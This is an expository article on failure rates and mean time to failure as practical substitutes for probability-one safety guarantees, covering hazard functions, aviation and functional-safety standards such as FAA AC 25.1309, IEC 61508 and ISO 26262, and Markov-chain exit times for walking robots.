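# Mean time to failure and failure rates as substitutes for probability-one safety

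## What a failure rate measures and why it replaces a guarantee

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of operation, such as an hour, flight, mile or decision, in a system or a population of similar systems. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time such a system runs before it first fails. Both measures belong to reliability theory, which nineteenth-century marine and life insurers used to set profitable premiums and which engineers now apply to anything from light bulbs to power stations. Control engineers, who design the rules by which a machine corrects its own course, would often prefer a stronger guarantee that the machine will stay safe forever with probability one, called almost-sure safety, but no controller can provide this for many noisy systems.

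*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example. The system's state is a single number. At each step the controller picks a value for it, and then a random push, drawn from the standard bell curve, moves it. The safe set (the states in which the system counts as not having failed) is the interval between −1 and 1. The best controller aims for zero every time, but the push still moves the state out of the interval with probability 0.32 per step, so the chance of lasting ten steps is about 2%. A wider interval lowers the chance of failure per step but never to zero, because the bell curve puts no limit on the size of a push. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) gives the general argument: if every step carries at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of failure, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is at most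 $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. This result depends on $\varepsilon$ staying fixed. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that if the noise dies away fast enough, a system can keep a positive chance of staying safe forever, even though no single push has an upper limit. For pushes of limited size and a bounded, closed safe set, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state exactly when the safe set contains a region that no possible push can make the system leave. Where neither condition holds, the system will eventually fail, and the useful question is how long that will take.

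### Survival, hazard and mean life

Failures can't be counted until someone defines what a failure is. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves that definition to the engineer and applies the same mathematics to a catastrophic breakdown as to a factory tool that drifts slightly out of specification.

Once the safe set is fixed, write $T$ for the exit time, the random time at which the system first leaves it. The survival function is the probability that this has not yet happened at time $t$:

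$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The survival probability $S(t)$ starts at 1 for a system that starts safe and can only go down. The probability of failure over a horizon (a stated period) of length $\tau$ is $1 - S(\tau)$. For a system that has reached age $t$ without failing, the probability of failure in the next $\tau$ hours is $1 - S(t+\tau)/S(t)$, which may be larger or smaller than for a new system.

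The hazard rate $h(t)$ is the rate of failure at age $t$ among the systems that have not yet failed. If $f(t)$ is the probability density of $T$, then

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)} = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln S(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

NIST compares the hazard to a car's speedometer, where a reading of 45 miles per hour holds for this instant and may change in the next. Like speed, a hazard is a rate, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. For example, a machine that tends to fail within months can have a hazard of 2 per year. Hazard multiplied by time approximates the chance of failure only over an interval short enough for the product to be small.

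The mean time to failure is the expected value of $T$, and it equals the area under the survival curve. To see why, note that $T$ is the total of all the instants at which the system is still running. The expected value of that total is the sum, over all instants, of the probability that the system is still running at each:

$$\text{MTTF} = E[T] = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt.$$

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the corresponding average for a system that is repaired or keeps operating after each failure. ASTM's *Standard Guide for General Reliability* (2021) warns against confusing it with mean time to failure, because a repaired item may be weaker than a new one and fail sooner. The two are equal when each repair leaves the item as good as new.

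### Conversions for a constant hazard

The hazard at every age determines the survival function, and the survival function determines the mean. Nobody can work backwards from the mean alone, or from the probability of failure over one horizon, because many different survival curves share the same single number. The conversions that engineers use every day depend on an extra assumption, that the hazard is a constant $\lambda$. The integral in the exponent then becomes $\lambda t$, and the rest follows:

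$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{MTTF} = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad P(\text{failure by }\tau) = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau} \approx \lambda\tau.$$

The approximation is good while $\lambda\tau$ is well below 1. A tolerable probability of failure $p$ over a horizon $\tau$ permits a hazard of up to $\lambda = -\ln(1-p)/\tau$. This exponential curve is the only survival function with a constant hazard. It is also memoryless, because $S(t+\tau)/S(t)$ equals $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ at any age $t$, so a machine that has run for ten years is as likely to survive the next $\tau$ as a new one.

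A machine with an MTTF of 1,000 hours has a hazard of 0.001 per hour. After 10 hours 99% of such machines are still working, after 100 hours 90%, and half have failed by hour 693. Only 37% are still working at 1,000 hours, so reading the MTTF as a promise of roughly 1,000 hours of service is wrong for nearly two machines in three. ASTM calculates that for 99% of units to survive 1,000 hours, the MTTF must be about 99,500 hours, or about a hundred times the period of interest. Its guide concludes that nobody should use an MTTF as a benchmark of reliability without calculating survival at some time that matters.

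The same arithmetic applies to systems that move in discrete steps. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, show that a controller which keeps the chance of failure at each step to at most $\delta$, from every safe state, survives $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. Guaranteeing 99% survival over 1,000 steps with this bound requires a $\delta$ of at most about one in 100,000. Almost-sure safety is ruled out when the chance of failure per step has a positive lower bound, because the system is then certain to fail eventually. The upper bound $\delta$ makes it possible to calculate how long that failure is likely to be delayed.

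Very small failure rates convert to implausibly long mean lives. A rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, used in aviation safety rules, corresponds to an MTTF of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. No single machine will last that long, because its parts will wear out, and the manufacturer will change the design, many centuries earlier. The rate describes the chance of failure per hour during the machine's working life before wear-out, and taking the reciprocal assumes that this rate continues indefinitely. eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* describes the same problem with disk drives, whose makers advertised a million hours between failures, or some 114 years, when disk drives had existed for only about 50. Such figures are extrapolated from shorter observations. If a thousand drives run for a thousand hours each and one fails, the rate is one failure per million hours, though no drive in the test has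 run for more than six weeks.

### Hazards that fall, stay level or rise

How far a real machine departs from the constant case depends on why it fails. ASTM sorts causes into three classes. Manufacturing defects kill some units early, and the hazard falls as the defective ones drop out. Accidents such as operator error or a foreign object in the engine can happen at any age, so their hazard is constant. Wear makes the hazard rise. Plotted over a product's life, the three form the "bathtub curve", which is high at both ends and flat along the bottom. NIST justifies the common use of the exponential formula on the grounds that most systems spend most of their lives on the flat part. ASTM is more cautious, noting that some products have no period of early failures and that in others the hazard climbs to a peak and then declines.

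The Weibull distribution adds one parameter to the constant-hazard model so that the hazard can also fall or rise over time. Its survival function is $S(t) = \exp(-(t/\alpha)^{\gamma})$, where $\alpha$ sets the time scale and $\gamma$ sets the shape. The hazard falls if $\gamma < 1$, stays constant if $\gamma = 1$ and rises if $\gamma > 1$. NIST's example is a car fuel pump with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha$ = 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of pumps fail within five years. Their mean life is about 7,200 hours, and using that mean in the constant-hazard formula gives 43% instead.

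Field data give some reason for caution about the flat part too. In *Disk Failures in the Real World*, Schroeder and Gibson (2007) examined replacement records from large computing sites and found that the times between disk replacements fit an exponential distribution poorly and were correlated over long stretches. A constant hazard with independent failures would produce neither pattern.

A falling hazard need not mean that any machine is getting better. Suppose that 10% of a batch are bad units with a constant hazard of 1 in 100 per hour, and 90% are good units with a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000. At the start the batch as a whole fails at 1.09 per thousand unit-hours. After 100 hours most of the bad units have gone and the rate is 0.49. After 500 hours it is 0.11, a tenth of the original figure, and every surviving unit is exactly as fragile as on its first day. Mi (1998), in *A new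 explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains the apparent paradox by this change in the make-up of the survivors. The algebra is short. Let $a$ and $b$ be the hazards of the bad and good units, and $w(t)$ the share of bad units among the survivors. The hazard of the batch is the average $h = wa + (1-w)b$, and differentiating gives

$$h'(t) = -\,w(1-w)(a-b)^2,$$

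which is negative as long as both kinds remain.

*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000), a reprint of work from 1963, reports the effect in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled failure times suggested a hazard that fell with time, but the data for each airplane fitted a constant hazard. Pooling can even hide wear, since a mixture of units whose individual hazards all rise may show a falling hazard for part of its life. The pooled hazard is correct for a buyer who draws a unit at random from the batch, but misleading for the owner of one particular airplane. A fall in the pooled rate is no evidence that maintenance has improved anything.

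### Adding up over a fleet

Expected failures add across machines, so if $N$ machines each run for $t$ hours at a constant failure rate $\lambda$, and the operator replaces each one as it fails, the expected number of failures is $N\lambda t$. If the machines have different rates and hours, the total is the sum of each machine's rate multiplied by its hours. Without replacement, the expected number is lower, $N(1-e^{-\lambda t})$, because failed machines accumulate no more hours, but the difference is negligible while $\lambda t$ is small.

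A million machines, each with an MTTF of 114,000 years, accumulate almost 8.8 billion hours in a year of continuous running, and their owners should expect about nine failures. The records that Schroeder and Gibson studied cover about 100,000 disks. If every disk in a population of that size had a true MTTF of 1,000,000 hours, one would fail every ten hours on average, or nearly 900 in a year. In a cluster of a million parts with the same MTTF, one would fail every hour on average.

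If the $N$ machines in a fleet fail independently, each with constant hazard $\lambda$, the probability that none fails by time $t$ is the product of their survival probabilities, $e^{-N\lambda t}$. The hazard for the fleet's first failure is therefore $N\lambda$, and the mean time to that failure is the individual MTTF divided by $N$.

Expected failures add whether or not the machines fail independently, so the expected number doesn't show whether failures will happen separately or all together. For example, an owner might have 1,000 copies of a device, each with a hazard of one in a million per hour. If the copies fail independently, the owner loses one about every 1,000 hours and can learn from each loss. If a single shared flaw stops all of them together, at a rate of one in a million per hour, the expected number of failures per hour is the same, but the owner sees no failures for a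 million hours on average and then loses every copy at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can't be predicted from the individual rates.

### What each measure leaves out

The mean leaves out the timing. The three products below all have an MTTF of 1,000 hours and differ only in the Weibull shape.

| Hazard | Failed by 10 hours | Failed by 100 hours | Failed by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
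| Falling ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 13% | 36% | 76% |
| Constant ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Rising ($\gamma = 1.5$) | 0.09% | 2.7% | 58% |

By the tenth hour, the product with the falling hazard has lost about 150 times as many units as the one with the rising hazard. A few of its units last so long that its average lifetime is still 1,000 hours, but that average doesn't help someone who needs the device to work on its first day.

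A probability of failure over a stated period is exact for that period but gives no information about the hour after. A 1% chance of failure within 1,000 hours is compatible with a constant hazard and a mean life of about 99,500 hours. It is also compatible with a batch of components in which 1% fail during those 1,000 hours and all the rest fail in hour 1,001.

A failure rate means nothing without a unit of exposure, such as the hours, flights, miles or decisions over which the failures occur. ASTM lists operating time, cycles such as flights, calendar days and occasional demands as common choices, and gives a way to convert demands to hours. If a device fails with small probability $p$ on each demand, and demands come every $a$ hours on average, its hazard is about $p/a$ per hour. A fire extinguisher that fails on one use in a thousand therefore has a rate of about $10^{-7}$ per hour in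 a house with one fire a year, and a rate some fifty times higher in a workshop with a fire every week. Hours can mislead even when they seem the natural unit. Jet engines are under more stress in takeoff and landing than in cruise, so a rate per flight hour from long-haul service is likely to be too low for the same engine on short flights.

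## Failure rates per hour in aviation and functional-safety standards

Aviation regulators limit failures per flight hour and set the lowest limits for failures with the worst consequences. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this principle to the systems of large passenger and cargo airplanes, such as flight controls and fire detectors. The binding regulation, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised, states these limits in words. For example, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), or Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, gives the matching numbers. The circular describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show compliance and is not legally binding.

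The FAA classifies failure conditions rather than broken parts. A failure condition is an effect on the airplane or on people, such as the loss of all electrical power, regardless of which combination of faults causes it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | About $10^{-3}$ or less |
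| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, death or serious injury of a few people | Extremely remote | About $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About $10^{-9}$ or less |

The FAA defines the terms in the third column by how often a condition should occur over the life of an airplane or a fleet. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of all airplanes of one type, and an extremely improbable one should never occur. The numerical limits fit these definitions for a fleet of moderate size. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a condition at the hazardous limit is expected to occur six times across the fleet, and one at the catastrophic limit 0.06 times. In a fleet ten times as large,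 the expected number for the catastrophic condition rises to 0.6, and "never" becomes hard to defend even though the rate per hour is the same.

The limits are approximate because data on component failures are rarely precise. The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times for a hazardous or catastrophic one, so $3 \times 10^{-9}$ can still count as "on the order of" $10^{-9}$. Some inputs are uncertain by much more than a factor of three. For calculations that involve a stall, the circular lists a probability of $10^{-5}$ per flight from service experience and another of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which is 200 times lower.

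### Where the limit of one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in airplane systems caused about 10% of them. It concluded that all system faults in a new design should together cause a severe accident less than once per ten million flight hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. The Concorde standard set no number for any individual catastrophic condition.

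A limit on the total is hard to apply. As *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European counterpart of the FAA circular, points out, nobody can tell whether a design meets it until someone has analysed every system on the airplane numerically. The British authority therefore assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

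The European document calls the choice of 100 arbitrary. *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, restates the result as a requirement that each system have less than a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in ten million flight hours.

The limit for each condition is inversely proportional to the assumed number of conditions, so if that number is wrong by some factor, the limit is wrong by the same factor.

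| Catastrophic failure conditions on the airplane | Limit for each that keeps the total at $10^{-7}$ | Total if each is at $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| 100 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

If 1,000 conditions were each at the limit, system faults alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes together did in the British estimate. If each condition used the factor-of-three tolerance, about 330 conditions would produce the same rate. These totals are worst cases, because most conditions on a real airplane may be far below the limit. An airplane with 50 conditions at $10^{-9}$ and 950 at $10^{-11}$ has a total of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is within the original target.

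The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982, when airplanes were acquiring more safety-critical systems, mainly to keep these additions from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit per condition can't do that by itself, because every new condition may add another $10^{-9}$ to the total. The FAA now justifies keeping the values by the acceptable service record of airplanes designed under them and the qualitative rules, rather than by the Concorde calculation. It also says the values are not targets for the accident rate.

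### Average probability per flight hour

Appendix F of the circular gives four steps for calculating the number that a manufacturer compares with the limit. The manufacturer estimates the length of an average flight, calculates the probability of the failure condition on each flight, averages this over the airplane's life or a full cycle of inspections, and divides by the average flight length. The calculation uses constant component failure rates from the flat part of the bathtub curve. If wear would increase a part's failure rate, the manufacturer may have to set a time for replacing it.

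For example, suppose two independent channels perform the same function, and the airplane loses it only if both fail. Each channel has a failure rate $\lambda$ of $10^{-6}$ per hour, and the average flight lasts $\tau = 5$ hours. If the crew checks both channels before every flight and mechanics repair any fault, the probability that both fail on the same flight is about $(\lambda\tau)^2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-11}$. Dividing by five hours gives $5 \times 10^{-12}$ per flight hour, which is 1/200 of the catastrophic limit.

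Now suppose that one of the channels can fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure, and that mechanics test it only every $T = 1{,}000$ hours, or 200 flights. By the end of flight $k$, the probability that this channel has failed is about $k\lambda\tau$, so the probability that both have failed is about $k(\lambda\tau)^2$. Since $k$ averages about 100, the average probability is about 100 times higher than before.

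If failures of both channels are latent, as they might be in a standby system used only in emergencies, the probability on flight $k$ is about $(k\lambda\tau)^2$. Its average over the 200 flights is close to a third of its final value. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* derives the averaging factors of one half and one third in the formulas below.

| When mechanics or crew check the channels | Average probability per flight hour | Result |
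|---|---|---|
| Both before every flight | $\lambda^2\tau$ | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| One before every flight, the other every 1,000 hours | $\lambda^2 T/2$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Both every 1,000 hours | $(\lambda T)^2/(3\tau)$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The parts are identical in all three cases, and the inspection schedule alone changes the result by a factor of about 13,000.

The published version of Appendix F has drawn criticism. The FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022) used a plain average for the third step,

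$$P_{\text{average per flight}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of the failure condition on flight $k$ and $N$ is the number of flights. After the public had commented on the draft, the FAA rewrote this step and split it into two cases. If nobody knows whether a part is working at the start of a flight, the new formula takes the probability that the part has failed by the end of a single flight and divides that by $N$. It does not specify which flight. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author helped to update an industry guide to these calculations, calls the new version incoherent and objects that the FAA made the change without further public comment.

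The mathematical objection is correct. In the example, one latent channel has an average probability of about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ of being in a failed state on any given flight. The published formula gives $5 \times 10^{-6}$ if the manufacturer uses the last of the 200 flights, and less if it uses an earlier one. The $5 \times 10^{-6}$ figure is roughly the probability that the channel breaks during one particular flight, which supports the article's suggestion that the FAA was trying to calculate a failure rate.

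MathPages argues that a failure rate is the wrong measure of a latent danger. Suppose that a fault that leaves an airplane one failure away from catastrophe occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, passengers take 70 flights on airplanes with the fault. If mechanics check for it only every 10,000 flights, passengers take up to 70,000 such flights, although the failure rate is the same. The circular is inconsistent about whether to use a rate. It defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times a condition is "predicted to occur", divided by total operating hours, which sounds like a rate. But the method given just before the new formula is still to add up the probabilities for all the flights and divide by the number of flights.

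The choice of formula matters for the standby system with two latent channels. Both channels end up failed about once per billion hours, which is at the limit for catastrophic failures, but the average from the draft's formula is 67 times higher. The average is the better measure of risk because the danger lasts until someone finds the fault. A manufacturer can still propose the draft's formula, since the circular describes only one acceptable method.

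Another disagreement is over how to calculate hourly rates for failures that matter only in one phase of flight. The FAA tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight, so that a long cruise doesn't lower the calculated rate for a dangerous landing. MathPages would always divide by the average flight length, because large jets fly at similar speeds and the result is then proportional to deaths per passenger-mile. Its example is a system with a failure rate of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour in the first half hour of each flight and zero afterwards, or $10^{-8}$ per flight. Dividing by flight length gives $10^{-9}$ on an airplane that makes ten-hour flights and $5 \times 10^{-9}$ on one that makes two-hour flights. The FAA's method gives $10^{-8}$ on both, because it measures risk by the number of takeoffs or landings rather than by distance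 travelled.

### Rules that apply whatever the rate

The FAA's regulation requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however rare the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would conclude they would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that judgement. The FAA also does not accept a calculated rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour as sufficient evidence if experience shows that the failure can occur.

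The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. The two-channel calculation assumes independence. If 1% of channel failures had a common cause that disabled both channels, complete failures would occur at $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times the limit for catastrophic failures and 2,000 times the rate calculated for two independent channels that the crew checks before every flight. Manufacturers must therefore look for shared weaknesses such as a common power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, leaking fluid, fire or the same maintenance mistake on both channels.

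Latent failures have their own limits, because an average over all flights can hide a few very dangerous ones. The regulation singles out catastrophic conditions that result from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. For these, the FAA requires the manufacturer to show three things:

- Adding further protection is impractical.
- Once the latent failure has happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe is remote, or about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour.
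- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

For a single latent failure, the probability in the last requirement is approximately its failure rate multiplied by its exposure time, the longest time between checks. The FAA originally proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if four or five other things also had to go wrong. The final rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise to minimise the time they stay hidden, and the circular offers 1/1000 as one way to show this.

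A design can meet the overall limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour and still break one of these rules. In one FAA example, a latent failure has a rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. Its probability reaches 4 in 1,000, so the design fails even though the probability of both failures in the pair occurring stays below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Checking every 250 hours would solve the problem. In another example, mechanics check every ten hours, so the latent failure's probability reaches only $10^{-5}$. But once it is present, either of two active failures would cause a catastrophe, and their rates add up to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. This design also fails, because the risk on flights with the latent failure is 30,000 times the usual catastrophic limit.

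The two numerical limits for latent failures do not guarantee $10^{-9}$ either, since $10^{-5}$ multiplied by 1/1000 is $10^{-8}$. If the probability of a latent failure is at the 1/1000 limit, the manufacturer must reduce the remaining risk to about $10^{-6}$ per hour to meet $10^{-9}$.

The failure-rate calculation excludes software errors. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements or the design. A design error makes every copy of a program go wrong in the same way when given the same input, and complex software has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned process of writing, reviewing and testing requirements and code that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe. This process gives grounds for confidence but does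 not produce a failure rate. For software, the usual standard is DO-178, from the aviation standards body RTCA. At its highest level, for software whose malfunction could be catastrophic, developers must trace the code to its requirements and show that their tests exercise each condition that can change a decision in the program.

The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that pilots or mechanics will make mistakes. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. The calculation used to meet the $10^{-9}$ limit therefore includes no failure rate for software errors or human mistakes. No practical test programme could verify the limit directly, and it has since become a benchmark in debates about AI.

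### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

Outside aviation, the most widely used general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electrical or electronic system working correctly, such as by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate the risk from the equipment without protection, decide how much a safety function must reduce it, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

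| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The middle column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. A failed shutdown system does no harm until it is needed, so the relevant measure is the probability that it will not work at that moment. The last column applies to functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a speed controller, where a dangerous failure is likely to cause harm before a routine test finds it. The values in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 hours, a little over a year. For a single safety system, the standard allows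 no claim of a failure probability below $10^{-5}$ on demand or a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour.

For rarely used functions, the probability of failure on demand depends on the proof test, a periodic test that reveals hidden dangerous failures. Suppose that such failures have a constant rate $\lambda$ and that each test, at intervals of $T$, restores the device to working order. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that the device has failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, or about $\lambda t$. This rises in nearly a straight line from zero to $\lambda T$, and its average is half the final value:

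$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A device that develops hidden failures at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour and is tested yearly has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, which is in the range for SIL 2. Monthly testing would reduce this to 0.00037, in the range for SIL 3, while testing every ten years would raise it to about 0.04, in the range for SIL 1. More frequent testing alone does not qualify a device for a higher level, because IEC 61508 also requires a minimum amount of redundancy or self-diagnosis and a more rigorous development process. As in aviation, engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures and deal with software errors through how they develop and check the program.

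The formula also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. If a yearly test misses 10% of them, those faults accumulate over the device's 20 years in service. The average probability of failure then rises to about 0.013, and the device drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Monthly tests would lower the average to about 0.0091, just inside SIL 2. Almost 0.009 of that comes from the faults that the test misses, which more frequent testing cannot reduce.

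Two independent devices with yearly tests, either of which can perform the shutdown, have an average probability of failure on demand of $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 0.000026, which is in the SIL 4 range. If 5% of failures disable both devices at once, these common-cause failures add about 0.00022 and lower the pair to SIL 3. They account for about nine-tenths of the total, so making the two devices more different from each other would help more than using better components.

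The FAA's limit of 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures applies to the probability at the end of the interval between checks, when it is highest, while the IEC's limits apply to the average. A part at the FAA's limit has an average probability of about 1 in 2,000, which would be in the IEC's range for SIL 3.

### The hardware target for cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. It has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, which depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Random hardware failures should violate each level D safety goal, such as preventing the steering from turning the wheels by itself, at an average rate of less than $10^{-8}$ per hour over the life of the car. The target for levels B and C is less than $10^{-7}$ per hour, and level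 A has no target.

The level D target is ten times the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures and equals the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. ISO 26262 has a milder version of the FAA's rule on single failures. At level D, at least 99% of the failure rate of the relevant hardware should come from faults that can't violate the goal by themselves. Of that share, no more than 10% should come from faults that could stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous. ISO 26262 again addresses software through the development process.

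The number of vehicles affects the expected number of failures more than the tenfold gap between the limits does. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, with hardware exactly at the level D target, would together violate one safety goal about four times a year. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, with one failure condition at the catastrophic limit, would average 0.003 events a year. But a single event in an airliner could kill hundreds of people, while a car that violates a safety goal may not crash.

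## Computing how long a noisy system stays safe

Under aviation and industrial standards, engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. But a walking robot can fall over on uneven ground even when every part is working. For such failures, engineers can compute the mean exit time using a model of how the system moves and how noise disturbs it. The calculation is exact if the system has a finite number of states. For systems that move continuously, a theory of rare events gives a good approximation, as long as the noise is weak and has no large, sudden shocks.

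### Chains with a failure state

A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. To study failure, engineers add an absorbing state, which represents every kind of failure and which the system can never leave. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that a system in safe state $i$ is in safe state $j$ one step later, and let $\mathbf{T}$ be the matrix of these probabilities. If row $i$ adds up to less than 1, the difference is the probability that a system in state $i$ fails at the next step.

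Now let $m_i$ be the expected number of steps to failure from state $i$. The system takes one step, and if it lands in safe state $j$ it can expect $m_j$ more:

$$m_i = 1 + \sum_j T_{ij}\,m_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{m} = \mathbf{1} + \mathbf{T}\mathbf{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{m} = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{T})^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

$\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The inverse exists whenever the system can reach failure, perhaps in several steps, from every safe state. It equals $\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{T} + \mathbf{T}^2 + \dots$, and the entries of $\mathbf{T}^n\mathbf{1}$ are the probabilities of surviving $n$ steps. The formula therefore sums the survival probabilities over all steps, just as the MTTF in continuous time is the area under the survival curve.

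As an example, suppose that a robot is either steady or stumbling. A steady robot stays steady with probability 0.99 and starts to stumble with probability 0.01. A stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.5, goes on stumbling with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.1. The equations are

$$m_{\text{steady}} = 1 + 0.99\,m_{\text{steady}} + 0.01\,m_{\text{stumbling}}, \qquad m_{\text{stumbling}} = 1 + 0.5\,m_{\text{steady}} + 0.4\,m_{\text{stumbling}},$$

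and their solution is 610 steps for a steady robot and 510 for a stumbling one. The two are fairly close because five stumbles out of six end in recovery, after which the robot is as good as one that never stumbled.

When the starting state matters so little, one number can describe the whole system. Consider a robot that has walked for a long time without falling. The probabilities that it is in each safe state settle down to fixed values $\boldsymbol\varphi$, which Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, call the metastable distribution. One more step multiplies all of these probabilities by the same factor:

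$$\boldsymbol\varphi\,\mathbf{T} = \lambda_2\,\boldsymbol\varphi.$$

The entries of $\boldsymbol\varphi$ add up to 1, so those of $\boldsymbol\varphi\mathbf{T}$ add up to $\lambda_2$. But that sum is the probability that the robot is still on its feet after the step. So $\lambda_2$ is the chance of surviving a step, for a robot whose starting state no longer matters, and the expected number of steps to failure is

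$$M = 1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_2}.$$

$\lambda_2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{T}$ and the second largest of the full chain. The full chain's largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the failure state, where all the probability ends up. In the example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.998356, which gives a mean time to failure of 608 steps. A robot that has been walking for a while is stumbling 1.64% of the time, and its chance of falling at the next step is a tenth of that, 0.164%.

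The third eigenvalue, $\lambda_3$, sets how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. It is 0.39 in the example, so the effect shrinks by 61% at each step and is gone long before the robot is likely to fall. Byl and Tedrake use the physicists' word metastable for a system like this, which stays near one mode of behaviour for a long time but is certain to leave it eventually. Diamonds are metastable, and so is the magnetisation of recording tape, which is why old tapes fade in storage. After a few steps, a metastable system's chance of failure per step settles at $1-\lambda_2$, so the constant hazard that engineers assumed for convenience in the first section follows here from the dynamics.

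The single number is less informative when several eigenvalues are close to 1. Byl and Tedrake found this in *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain* for a simulated walker that repeatedly crossed the same stretch of ground, as a laboratory robot tethered to a boom does. Its probabilities kept cycling with the terrain instead of settling, so the average over many steps can hide stretches where a fall is much more likely.

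### Walking machines on rough ground

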